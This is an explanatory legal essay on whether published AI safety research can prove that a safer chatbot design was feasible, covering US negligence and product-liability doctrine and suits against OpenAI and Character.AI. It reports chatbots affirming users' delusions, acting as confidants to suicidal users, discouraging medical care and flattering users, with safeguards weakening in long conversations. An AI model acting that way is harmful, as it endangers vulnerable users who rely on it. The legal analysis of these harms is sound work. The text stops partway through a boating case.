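# Published AI safety research as evidence that a safer design was feasible

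## What an injured person must prove about a product's design

In the United States, a person injured by a product can sue its maker for designing it in an unreasonably dangerous way. To win, the injured person usually has to show that a different design would have prevented or lessened the injury at a reasonable cost. Lawyers call this a reasonable alternative design, and they call it feasible if the maker could have built and used it by the time the product went on sale. For a ladder or a car seat, the evidence comes from engineers, rival products and the maker's own files. For artificial intelligence (AI) systems, an unusual amount of the evidence is public, because developers and outside researchers publish studies of how these systems go wrong and what makes them safer.

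In a hypothetical case, a man of twenty-two talks to a chatbot every night for three months while his mental state worsens. The chatbot agrees with his growing belief that his family is plotting against him, and when he writes about killing himself, it carries on as his confidant. He survives a suicide attempt with lasting injuries. In the same hypothetical, ten months before the company released the chatbot, a university group had published a paper on a training method that halved the rate at which a similar model went along with delusions and suicidal plans. The method slightly increased over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Real suits resemble this one. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over their son's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful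 death, strict products liability and negligence. How much the paper helps the man depends on which of these claims he brings and on how his state's courts define a defect.

### Negligence and the price of a precaution

A defendant is negligent when it fails to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, and so harms someone to whom it owed that care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The plaintiff must prove that each is more likely than not.

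Duty is seldom hard to establish. Modern courts assume a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, though they make exceptions, especially when a third party did the harm. The man's physical injuries also qualify as harm. If he had suffered only distress, he might have had no claim in some states.

Causation is harder to prove. The injured person must show that he would not have been harmed but for the company's failure, and that harm of this general kind was foreseeable. Suppose the published method would have prevented exactly half of such injuries. Without more evidence about his case, the chance that it would have prevented his own is 50 percent, just short of "more likely than not". He needs evidence specific to his case, such as transcripts showing that the chatbot's replies changed his course of action. Defendants contest this element first. In the Raine case,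 OpenAI answered that the boy's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

Breach is where the paper does most of its work. The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man employed to mind it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard, and he put the answer as an inequality. Let B be the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. The owner owes the precaution when

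B < P × L

Few safeguards remove a risk altogether, so B should be compared with only the part of the loss that the safeguard would have prevented. Suppose a chatbot contributes to ten serious injuries a year, at an average loss of $3 million each, or $30 million in all. The safeguard costs $4 million a year in computing, engineering and customer annoyance at needless refusals. If it halves the injuries, as the paper's tests suggest, it prevents $15 million in losses and the company should have used it. If it prevents only one injury in ten in real use, it prevents $3 million in losses and the company had no duty to adopt it. The answer therefore depends on how well the paper's result carries over from the laboratory.

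A jury can decide what a reasonable developer would have done without doing this arithmetic, and it usually lacks good enough figures to do it. Choi describes the standard as objective: a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and keeping up with the rest of the industry is no defence if the whole industry lags behind. But he adds that a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not yet well established in practice. That qualification could defeat the man's claim. A ten-month-old result from a single group may count as something every competent developer knew, or as a finding that nobody had yet tried at scale. Choi also thinks that the standard for doctors and lawyers may suit AI better for now, because the field has so little agreement on method. Under that standard, professionals are liable only for departing from an established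 custom, so the paper would count for little until other developers had begun to use the method.

### Strict liability and the search for a yardstick

The man can also argue that the chatbot itself was defective. Under strict liability, in principle, a seller pays for the harm a defective product causes, however careful the seller was. This works well for a bottle that leaves the factory cracked, because a jury can compare it with sound bottles. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every unit has it and the jury has no sound one to compare. Courts therefore need another test, and the test varies among states.

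The most widely used test is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts may adopt it or not. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009), Twerski and Henderson, the two professors who drafted the rule, say they wrote Hand's negligence formula into it. They kept the word "negligence" out of the rule itself because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability and they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". The rule is a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's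 dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer, so the liability it imposes is strict mostly in name.

The man must also offer a safer version of the same sort of product. He cannot argue that chatbots that act as a friend do more harm than good and should not be sold. Twerski and Henderson call liability on that ground "category liability" and report that American courts have almost universally refused to impose it. Most courts judge a seller by the knowledge available at the time of sale, so a paper published ten months before release can help the man in a way that one published ten months after cannot.

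In 2009 Twerski and Henderson counted 25 jurisdictions that required a plaintiff to prove an alternative design. Louisiana, Mississippi, New Jersey, North Carolina and Texas did so by statute and the other twenty by judicial decision. Under Alabama's leading case, the plaintiff must show that a safer, practical design was available when the manufacturer made the product, that it would have reduced the injuries, and that it still makes sense after weighing cost, intended use and desirability. A federal court applying Texas law overturned a jury's verdict against a ladder manufacturer because the plaintiff's expert had never evaluated the risks the alternative design would introduce. For a chatbot, over-refusal is one such risk, and an expert who didn't evaluate it would be open to the same challenge.

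The two professors go further and argue that courts nearly everywhere apply the requirement, whatever they call it. Missouri is their best example. Its supreme court has expressly declined to require an alternative design, yet courts applying Missouri law regularly dismiss design claims when the plaintiff's expert cannot support an alternative. The professors were defending their own rule, however, and some judges have resisted it. In 2001 Wisconsin's supreme court objected that section 2(b) made strict liability harder to prove than negligence, though the state's legislature adopted much the same rule ten years later. Florida's supreme court rejected the requirement in 2015 and kept the consumer expectations test, which matters here because several of the chatbot cases arose in Florida.

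Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Jurors decide this largely from their own experience, and technical papers matter little because ordinary users do not base their expectations on machine-learning research. The test may suit the man well, since most people would not expect a chatbot to encourage a suicide, and he could make that point without an expert. Twerski and Henderson regard the test as little better than a "jury's whim". They cite an Illinois case in which the driver's seat of a Ford Escort gave way in a high-speed rear-end collision. Drivers do not expect a seat to do that, but a stiffer seat might have hurt more people in milder collisions, which are far more common. Similarly, a chatbot that ended every conversation in which someone mentioned death might have protected this man but failed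 many grieving people. As Twerski and Henderson read Illinois law, either side can introduce evidence of risks and benefits, and the jury must then weigh expectations as one factor among several.

California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove that a design was defective. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the state's supreme court held that a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Relevant factors include how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product's usefulness. One reason the court gave for shifting the burden is that manufacturers have most of the evidence about their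 designs. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer expectations test to products and accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience, so technically complicated cases must be decided by weighing risks and benefits.

In California, the man does not need the paper to get his design claim before a jury, but he would be unwise to leave it out. Once the company's witnesses testify that no better method existed or that every alternative would have ruined the product, a published result that includes a safer method's measured drawbacks is about the best answer he could have. In Alabama or Texas, he needs that kind of proof to reach the jury at all.

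### Whether a chatbot is a product at all

These design tests apply only if the thing that caused the harm is a product. The Restatement definition covers tangible personal property, but it can also include intangible things, such as software or electricity, when people distribute and use them in much the same way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a commentary in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service and says it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

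The main ruling on chatbots so far came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent much of his last year talking to the artificial characters on the app Character.AI. The court refused the company's request to dismiss the case and held that the app was a product so far as the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the design defects the mother alleged: characters programmed to use human mannerisms, no check on users' ages, no way for users to exclude indecent content, and no means of reporting trouble. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those defects. It also let claims proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because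 the complaint alleged that Google's technology underlay the app. At that stage, the court declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech under the First Amendment.

The ruling carries limited weight. On a motion to dismiss, a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so nobody had yet proved that any of those features was defective or that a better one would have saved the boy. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, before a trial or any appeals court review of the reasoning, so nobody will prove either point in that case.

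Judges in California have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for treating apps as products, describes the split fairly. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the trial court threw out the product claims, reasoning that social media platforms are intangible and that everyone uses them differently. The case still ended in a verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026. The judge in *Neville v. Snap* called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. In the parallel federal litigation, the court declined to classify whole platforms as products or services but held that particular features could be products.

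That last approach is the most useful to someone with a safety paper, because a paper normally tests one change to a system rather than the whole system. The reasoning in *K.G.M.* is a greater threat to the man's case, since two people's chatbot conversations have even less in common than two social media feeds. SCOCAblog replies that a hammer is a product whether its owner uses it to build a house or hang a picture, and that what counts is the thing the maker put on the market. This reply works reasonably well for a chatbot, since millions of users may be talking to copies of the same model. It works less well against Choi's doubt that teams of people keep managing and servicing an AI system after its release, which looks more like a service than selling a hammer does.

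OpenAI has taken the opposite position from the *Garcia* court. In autumn 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one", and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In an earlier motion in one of the suits, OpenAI had instead disputed negligence, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

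OpenAI also makes the service argument in San Francisco, where Judge Ethan Schulman is handling the coordinated state cases about harm to ChatGPT's users. The court joined twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question. A ruling there would not bind other courts, but it would cover more chatbot injuries than any decision so far.

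The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants under the directive will still have to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but they will not have to argue that software is a product.

### Negligent design as the way round

An American plaintiff who fails to establish that an AI system is a product can still go to trial on a negligence claim. Negligence concerns the company's conduct, so a jury can find that a developer designed its system carelessly without anyone deciding that question. The *K.G.M.* verdict rested on negligence for this reason. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect under both strict liability and negligence. The evidence about alternative designs is largely the same for both claims,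 because under each the jury has to consider what else the developer could have done, how much good it would have done, and what drawbacks it would have had.

In California, the main difference between strict liability and negligence claims is the burden of proof. Under strict liability, Barker requires the defendant to justify its design. A negligence plaintiff has to prove that the developer acted unreasonably, and so relies more on published research.

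In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that negligence should be the main basis of liability for models like those behind ChatGPT. Product liability, in his view, fits badly when a developer gives its model away for others to run or uses it only inside the company, and it focuses too much on consumers' interests when the victim may be a stranger. He would also require less proof. If a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly violates legitimate expectations of safety, he would let the plaintiff reach a jury with no further evidence of carelessness. Product law already has a similar rule for goods that fail at their basic job, such as a new car whose steering gives out on the way home from the dealer. If a court accepted this proposal, the plaintiff would not need the published paper in the worst cases.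 It is still only a proposal, so the man in the example should expect to have to prove what a careful developer would have done.

### What "design" means for a chatbot

To name an alternative design, an injured person must first say which part of the system he would change. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it its abilities and many habits that nobody chose. They then train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. This stage strongly influences whether the model tends to flatter users, contradict them, or send them to a crisis line when they are distressed. Standing written instructions, which users do not normally see, further adjust its manner. The developer can also add filters, usually smaller models, that check what users write and what the chatbot replies and can block either. Monitors can look for signs of danger across a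 long conversation or an account. The product also has ordinary features such as age checks, parental controls, session time limits, a memory of earlier conversations, and a button for reporting problems.

All of these are design in the legal sense, because the developer chooses them in advance and they apply to a whole class of users. A single bad reply is evidence about a design rather than a design itself, just as a collapsed seat is evidence about how Ford built its seats.

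The strength of a design claim depends partly on which layer of the product the injured person challenges. After *Garcia*, a claim about a missing age check or reporting tool is fairly safe, because those features have nothing to do with the content of what the chatbot wrote. A claim that the developer should have trained the model to be less agreeable is more open to challenge, because that training is meant to change the model's words, and the developer can argue that the complaint is really about expression. The line is not sharp, since the mother in *Garcia* was able to include human mannerisms in her list of defects. Some layers are also easier to change than others. A developer can usually add a filter to a finished product, while retraining a model takes longer and may alter behaviour that nobody wanted to change.

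### The documents

Published safety papers are one of the four main kinds of public evidence that a safer choice existed. They identify a hazard in AI models or test a way to reduce it. They may come from a university, a competitor or the defendant's own staff, and a paper by the defendant's staff also helps to prove that the company knew about the danger. A good paper reports how often the bad behaviour occurred with and without the change and how much the change reduced useful answers, which are the numbers a jury would want. These figures usually come from a model other than the one that did the harm.

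Developers publish a system card with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. The card concerns the actual product, or something close to it, and dates from its release, so it is good evidence of what the developer had measured by then. If a card reports that the new model endorsed delusions more often than the previous one, the previous model could be seen as an alternative design that the company had already built.

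Safety frameworks are public policies in which a developer sets out what tests it will run and what protections it will add as its models become more capable. An injured person can use them to hold a company to its own account of reasonable care. Most of them concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, so a family suing over a suicide may find little in them that applies.

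An injured person can also point to safeguards that rivals already use, which outsiders can learn about from help pages and product announcements or by trying the product. If a competitor runs a crisis filter for millions of paying customers, that is strong evidence that such a filter is practicable, whatever the research literature contains. The evidence can also come from the defendant's own product. According to Bloomberg Government, the Raines alleged that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

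## The case that published research proves a safer design was available

The best argument for the man in the example is that the company could have learned about both the danger and a remedy from published research. Researchers had already measured how readily chatbots go along with delusions and suicidal plans, and had tested a remedy whose main drawback was some needless refusals. The company released its chatbot without the remedy, and the man then suffered the harm the researchers had described. A jury that accepts all of this has most of what it needs to find negligence or a design defect, though he must still prove that the remedy would have made a difference in his case.

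One document rarely supports the whole argument, so the plaintiff's lawyers will combine evidence from several sources. A university paper, for example, does not show what the company's managers had read, and a rival's help page seldom gives error rates.

### What each kind of document can prove

The developer's own research is the best evidence that it knew of the danger. If the company's staff wrote the paper, the company can hardly argue that nobody foresaw it, and if they tested the remedy on one of its models, it will also struggle to dismiss the remedy as an outsider's theory.

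Knowledge also matters for punitive damages, which a jury awards on top of compensation to punish conduct such as knowingly ignoring a serious danger. In California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, and if the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must be responsible for that disregard. A paper by two of the company's researchers does not prove that any executive knew of it, so the man's lawyers would also want the emails in which employees shared it.

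Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, filed in San Francisco in 2026, uses OpenAI's research in this way. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that the ChatGPT model GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and then encouraged a suicide attempt, which he survived. On March 21, 2025, about a week before the attempt, OpenAI had published a study linking emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness and isolation. The study helps Lines prove that OpenAI knew of the general danger. But OpenAI published it ten months after releasing GPT-4o, and a developer can't determine what to change from a correlation with loneliness.

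A system card can give a plaintiff both a measured risk and a safer comparison in the previous model, but real cards are often less helpful. In its *Complaint* for Scott Winters, a pastor, Tech Justice Law alleges that GPT-4o discouraged him from seeking medical care for weeks before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him in July 2025. The firm cites GPT-4o's system card, in which OpenAI acknowledged that emotional over-reliance and medical uses needed more research. OpenAI published the card in August 2024, eleven months before the injury but three months after the model's release. Winters can use it as evidence of a warning, but it contains no failure rate or remedy. The timing may matter less than it would for a product that stays the same after sale, because OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after release and a plaintiff can argue that each update was another chance to fix the problem.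 Courts have not settled how to determine the date of sale for a product that changes every few months.

If two competitors run a monitor that looks for signs of distress over a long conversation and brings in a crisis service, the company can also no longer say that such a monitor costs too much or would drive customers away. However, outsiders can usually see only that the monitor exists. The competitors probably don't disclose how many people in danger it misses or how many others it interrupts for no reason.

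Academic work helps a plaintiff most when the company says it did not know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. The court required them to keep up with scientific advances and presumed they knew what those advances had revealed. *Borel* was about a failure to warn, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that never read the literature on its own kind of model. The presumption is stronger for a danger that many groups have reported than for a single ten-month-old result. University researchers also have no product to defend, which may make a jury more likely to believe them.

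### Designs that nobody has sold

The company may answer that no developer was using the published method when it released the chatbot. Under the Restatement, this is relevant but not a complete defence. Two of the official comments on section 2(b), which explain how the rule is meant to work, favour a plaintiff who relies on research.

Comment d covers industry practice and the state of the art (the safety knowledge and technology available when the product went on sale). The defendant may show that its design was as safe as any on the market, and the jury may consider that. But if an expert testifies that the company could practicably have adopted a safer design, the jury may find a defect even if no manufacturer had used that design or considered it for commercial use.

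Under comment f, a plaintiff's expert need not build a prototype if the testimony reasonably supports the conclusion that the maker could have adopted the design when it sold the product. The plaintiff also need not set out the costs and benefits in detail, because much of the relevant data is out of the plaintiff's reach. Another product on the market can serve as the reasonable alternative if it does much the same job at lower risk and comparable cost.

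These comments help the man in the example more than they would help most plaintiffs. An expert in a ladder case may have only a drawing of the safer design, but here researchers have already built the alternative, run it on a similar model, and counted both the dangerous replies it prevented and the harmless requests it blocked. Their work is close to a prototype, which comment f does not require him to produce.

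Comment f also requires the jury to consider the product's overall safety, so a plaintiff's alternative design fails if it introduces other dangers as great as the one it removes. The Texas ladder case failed because the plaintiff's expert had not examined such dangers.

Lawyers have long treated *The T.J. Hooper*, which Judge Learned Hand decided in 1932, as the main authority that an entire industry can be negligent, though the case was formally about whether two tugs were seaworthy. The tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, the masters would have heard the weather forecasts and could have taken shelter, as other tugs did. The owners argued that tugs did not generally carry radios. Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable, but that courts must in the end decide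 what care requires, because a "whole calling" may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Hand also had an easier ground for the decision. Some tug owners had already fitted radios, so there was no settled custom against fitting them, and he wrote that those owners "were right, and the others too slack". The same reasoning applies to a developer that leaves out distress monitoring after several competitors have installed it. The developer cannot appeal to custom, because the industry is divided, and its competitors' choice is some evidence of what a careful company would do.

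The case helps a plaintiff less if he has only a paper. A tug owner could buy a suitable receiver in a shop, and it was cheap and fairly reliable. A training method that one group has tried on one model is not yet a ready-made device like that. The man's lawyers should look for a company that has used the method, or something like it, before they rely on Hand.

### The alternatives named in the suits against OpenAI

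The complaints against OpenAI rely less on research than this argument suggests. A complaint contains only the plaintiff's allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Some allegations quote documents OpenAI published, which anyone can check. Others concern motives or internal data, such as the Raines' allegation that OpenAI's records showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises among users after May 2024. The Raines make this allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot yet prove it.

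The strongest alternative design in the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* is one they say OpenAI had already used. From July 2022 to May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to answer requests for self-harm content with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was to give users discussing mental health space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, two months before Adam Raine died, OpenAI also moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content, which still included copyrighted material, to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

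If the Raines can prove this history, they hardly need a research paper to show that the old rule was feasible, because OpenAI had applied it to ChatGPT from the launch in November 2022 until May 2024. It is harder to say whether the rule would have been safer. The old guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and the Raines read them as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A teenager writing that he feels hopeless is not obviously asking for such content, so someone would need to test how the older models replied to messages like his. A bare refusal might also leave a person in danger with nobody to talk to. The Raines themselves cite a September 2025 letter in which clinicians recommended instead that the chatbot state that it is not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

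Their other main alternative is to end dangerous conversations automatically. They argue that OpenAI already did this for copyright, and Lines and Winters make the same argument in nearly the same words. The examples in the Raines' complaint do not quite support it. ChatGPT declined when a user asked for the full text of a book. When Adam asked for an image of a famous person, it declined and offered to help with something else. In both cases ChatGPT refused a single request, and the user could carry on. This helps the Raines by showing that OpenAI could make its model turn down a category of request, but it does not show that OpenAI had a working feature for ending a conversation. It is also easier to recognise a request for a whole book than to tell a suicidal message from a dark joke or a line in a short story.

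A cut-off needs a trigger, and the Raines have better evidence for one. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for signs of harm, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. If those figures are right, a rule that stopped the conversation and sent him to human help above 90 percent would have taken effect 23 times. This goes some way towards proving causation, which requires evidence about one particular person that no published paper could supply.

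The same records also help OpenAI. The Raines themselves say the system gave the last image Adam uploaded a score of zero for self-harm, so a cut-off based on that score would have missed it. They also claim, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the system detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. A jury weighing the alternative design would also need to know how often it would interrupt people who were in no danger, which that figure does not show.

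Some of the Raines' alternatives need no change to the model. The family asks the court to order age checks, parental consent for minors, reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and audits every three months. These are ordinary product features, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that they were beyond the technology of 2024. It could argue that they would reduce users' privacy, or that a sixteen-year-old would have got round them.

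The complaints mostly use research and system cards as evidence of danger, and much of that evidence came late. The Raines rely on the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published in August 2025. They infer from it that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which the model scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions. In longer exchanges, it scored 73.5 percent. These figures are excellent evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous in the way people actually used it, because they concern the model that Adam used. But the card appeared four months after his death. To prove that OpenAI knew earlier, the Raines cite a company post, published on the day they sued, in which OpenAI said it had "learned over time" that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI did not say in the post when it had learned this. The Raines could also argue that longer tests were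 an obvious precaution for a product built for long conversations, so failing to run them was careless whatever OpenAI knew.

Lines has a similar problem with dates. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, the chatbot declined when he asked it to speak as God. Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI therefore had the tools all along. The change is good evidence that a safer ChatGPT was possible by October, but weaker evidence that it was possible in March, since OpenAI may have spent the months between working out how to do it. Other rules limit how a plaintiff may use improvements made after an injury.

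The same complaint cites OpenAI's October announcement that about 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The law firm puts this at roughly 800,000 people, but 0.07 percent of 800 million is 560,000. Even the lower number makes it hard to call such a crisis unforeseeable, at least from the time OpenAI had the figures. The law firm's estimate of GPT-4o's failure rate is weaker evidence because it relies on tests of later models.

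The complaints rely less on outside research. Those for Lines and Winters both cite a 2025 conference paper by Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues on how chatbots acting as counsellors violate ethical standards. Winters also cites a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, a separate product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers tested it on 60 medical cases under 16 sets of conditions and found that it missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. Neither study can show what OpenAI should have known when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Winters had not used ChatGPT Health before his injury.

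Winters's own transcripts may suggest a better alternative than the copyright comparison does. Tech Justice Law argues that a careful company would have put hard stops on conversations involving medical care. But it also alleges that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, and hard stops would cut off much harmless and useful advice. In October 2024, ChatGPT told Winters when to seek medical attention and to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such reminders became rarer as his conversations grew longer. Keeping the reminders in long conversations would be a far smaller change than adding hard stops, and ChatGPT was already able to give them.

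None of the three complaints names a rival's safeguard in its design-defect claims, though that may be the most persuasive evidence that a safer design was feasible. The complaints mention competitors mainly to explain OpenAI's haste. The Raines allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved GPT-4o's launch up to the day before a Google event and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. The lawyers may have found no rival that handled distress much better at the time, or they may be saving the comparison for their experts. They can also wait, because under *Barker*, once a Californian plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, OpenAI must justify the design. It is simpler to allege in a complaint that OpenAI had the safeguard itself and chose not to use it.

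### Where the San Francisco cases stand

The coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), began with eight suits. Seven sets of plaintiffs asked for coordination, and OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later suit. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which covered twelve cases. He paused the cases until a coordination judge took over and barred motions in the meantime about discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. He found the cases complex and suitable for joint management, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

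In their petition, the plaintiffs described a common set of design choices: a lasting memory of personal details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, encouragement to keep talking, and constant availability. They supported their account of the dangers with academic work, including a 2023 article in *Frontiers in Digital Health* on mental-health chatbots. Unlike most of the research cited in the complaints, that article came out before GPT-4o.

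The suits by Lines and Winters are not among the twelve in the February order, and more have followed. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe the states' actions as coordinated but separately filed. On December 1, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The alternative designs in their complaints therefore remain allegations.

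## The case that a research result is not yet a usable design

A developer's best answer to the published paper is that it describes an experiment, not a product a company could sell. The researchers changed one model in one way and scored it on one set of questions. They didn't have to keep it useful to millions of people or find out what else the change had altered. The developer can add that, even if the method works, nobody has proved it would have saved this man. Lawyers who defend AI companies rely on such points. Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), an analysis from the defence side, lists causation and feasible alternative design among the traditional requirements that still limit these claims.

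### From an experiment to a working product

Suppose the university group in the hypothetical used a small model because it couldn't afford to retrain a larger one. The company's chatbot runs on a far larger model, and later stages of its training, which the researchers knew nothing about, might have undone the improvement. The test questions are also a weakness, because researchers often write messages in which the danger is plain so that they can score the replies consistently. The man wrote to the chatbot every night for three months, and few of his messages would have made the danger that plain.

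OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that training a model to refuse bad requests can leave it brittle when users obscure their intent. The Raines cite GPT-4o's lower score in longer exchanges as proof of danger, but that lower score also suggests that a good result on a short test is weak evidence of how a model will perform in long conversations. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that rates media and technology for families, found the same pattern when it assessed how chatbots respond to teenagers who want mental-health support.

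The man's lawyers can reply that developers also rely on test results, sometimes with good reason. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter users less and tested it on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, where the main model's flattery score was about two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's. When the company measured replies to real users, flattery had fallen by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones, close to what the test had predicted.

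But OpenAI was testing its own model on messages like those its users send, and a university usually has neither its own model nor such messages. Even within OpenAI, one model can do much worse than another on a safety test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 gives scores for difficult conversations about mental health, where 1 would mean no unsafe replies. The fast version scored 0.883, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.684. Perhaps the remedy worked less well in the reasoning version, or perhaps OpenAI put less work into that version.

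Doubts about whether the method would have carried over count against the company in California, where it must justify its design under *Barker*, and against the man in Texas. His expert there would be wise to repeat the experiment on a large model, with conversations as long as his. The company had ten months to run that experiment on the right model, and a jury may wonder why it didn't.

### Side effects

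Since the jury must consider the product's overall safety, the developer will look for, and may well find, something the safeguard would have made worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's main model was significantly better than GPT-4o at declining to help with illicit activity, but significantly worse at avoiding threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content to be of low severity.

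The scores below all come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 and cover three successive versions of ChatGPT's fast model. "Emotional reliance" refers to replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Test (higher is safer) | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
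| Self-harm: intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| Harassment | 0.683 | 0.745 | 0.836 |

GPT-5.1 improved on harassment and very slightly on self-harm, but did worse on mental health and emotional reliance. Some of these differences may be noise. OpenAI also reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 had become worse at handling self-harm messages that include an image, the kind Adam Raine sent on his last night. A developer can fairly say that it cannot be sure changing one behaviour will leave the others unchanged.

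The same figures help plaintiffs, because the October update made the model much safer in conversations about mental health without lowering any other score in the table. In a fuller comparison of the August and October versions, OpenAI reported gains in twelve of thirteen categories and a loss of less than one percentage point in the thirteenth, extremism. A person whom GPT-5.1 harmed during a psychotic episode could also name the October version as the safer alternative. OpenAI would struggle to argue that this version was infeasible, because it had just sold it. It would have to argue that GPT-5.1 was safer overall, and the jury would have to weigh a few points on psychosis against a few on harassment.

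None of these tests measures usefulness. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 1. The company can therefore still argue that the safer version failed too many ordinary users, but it would need other figures to prove that.

### Whether the method was available in time

In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's fishing boat hit a partly submerged tree stump and threw him into the water. With its motor still running, the boat turned back towards the stump, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out. They sued the dealer, Boatland, which had sold the boat that March.

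Racing boats had used home-made kill switches for thirty years. The inventor George Horton applied for a patent on a simple one in January 1973 but kept the idea to himself until he received the patent the following year. Boatland's witnesses testified that nobody could buy a kill switch when Boatland sold the boat, and the jury did not find the boat defective.

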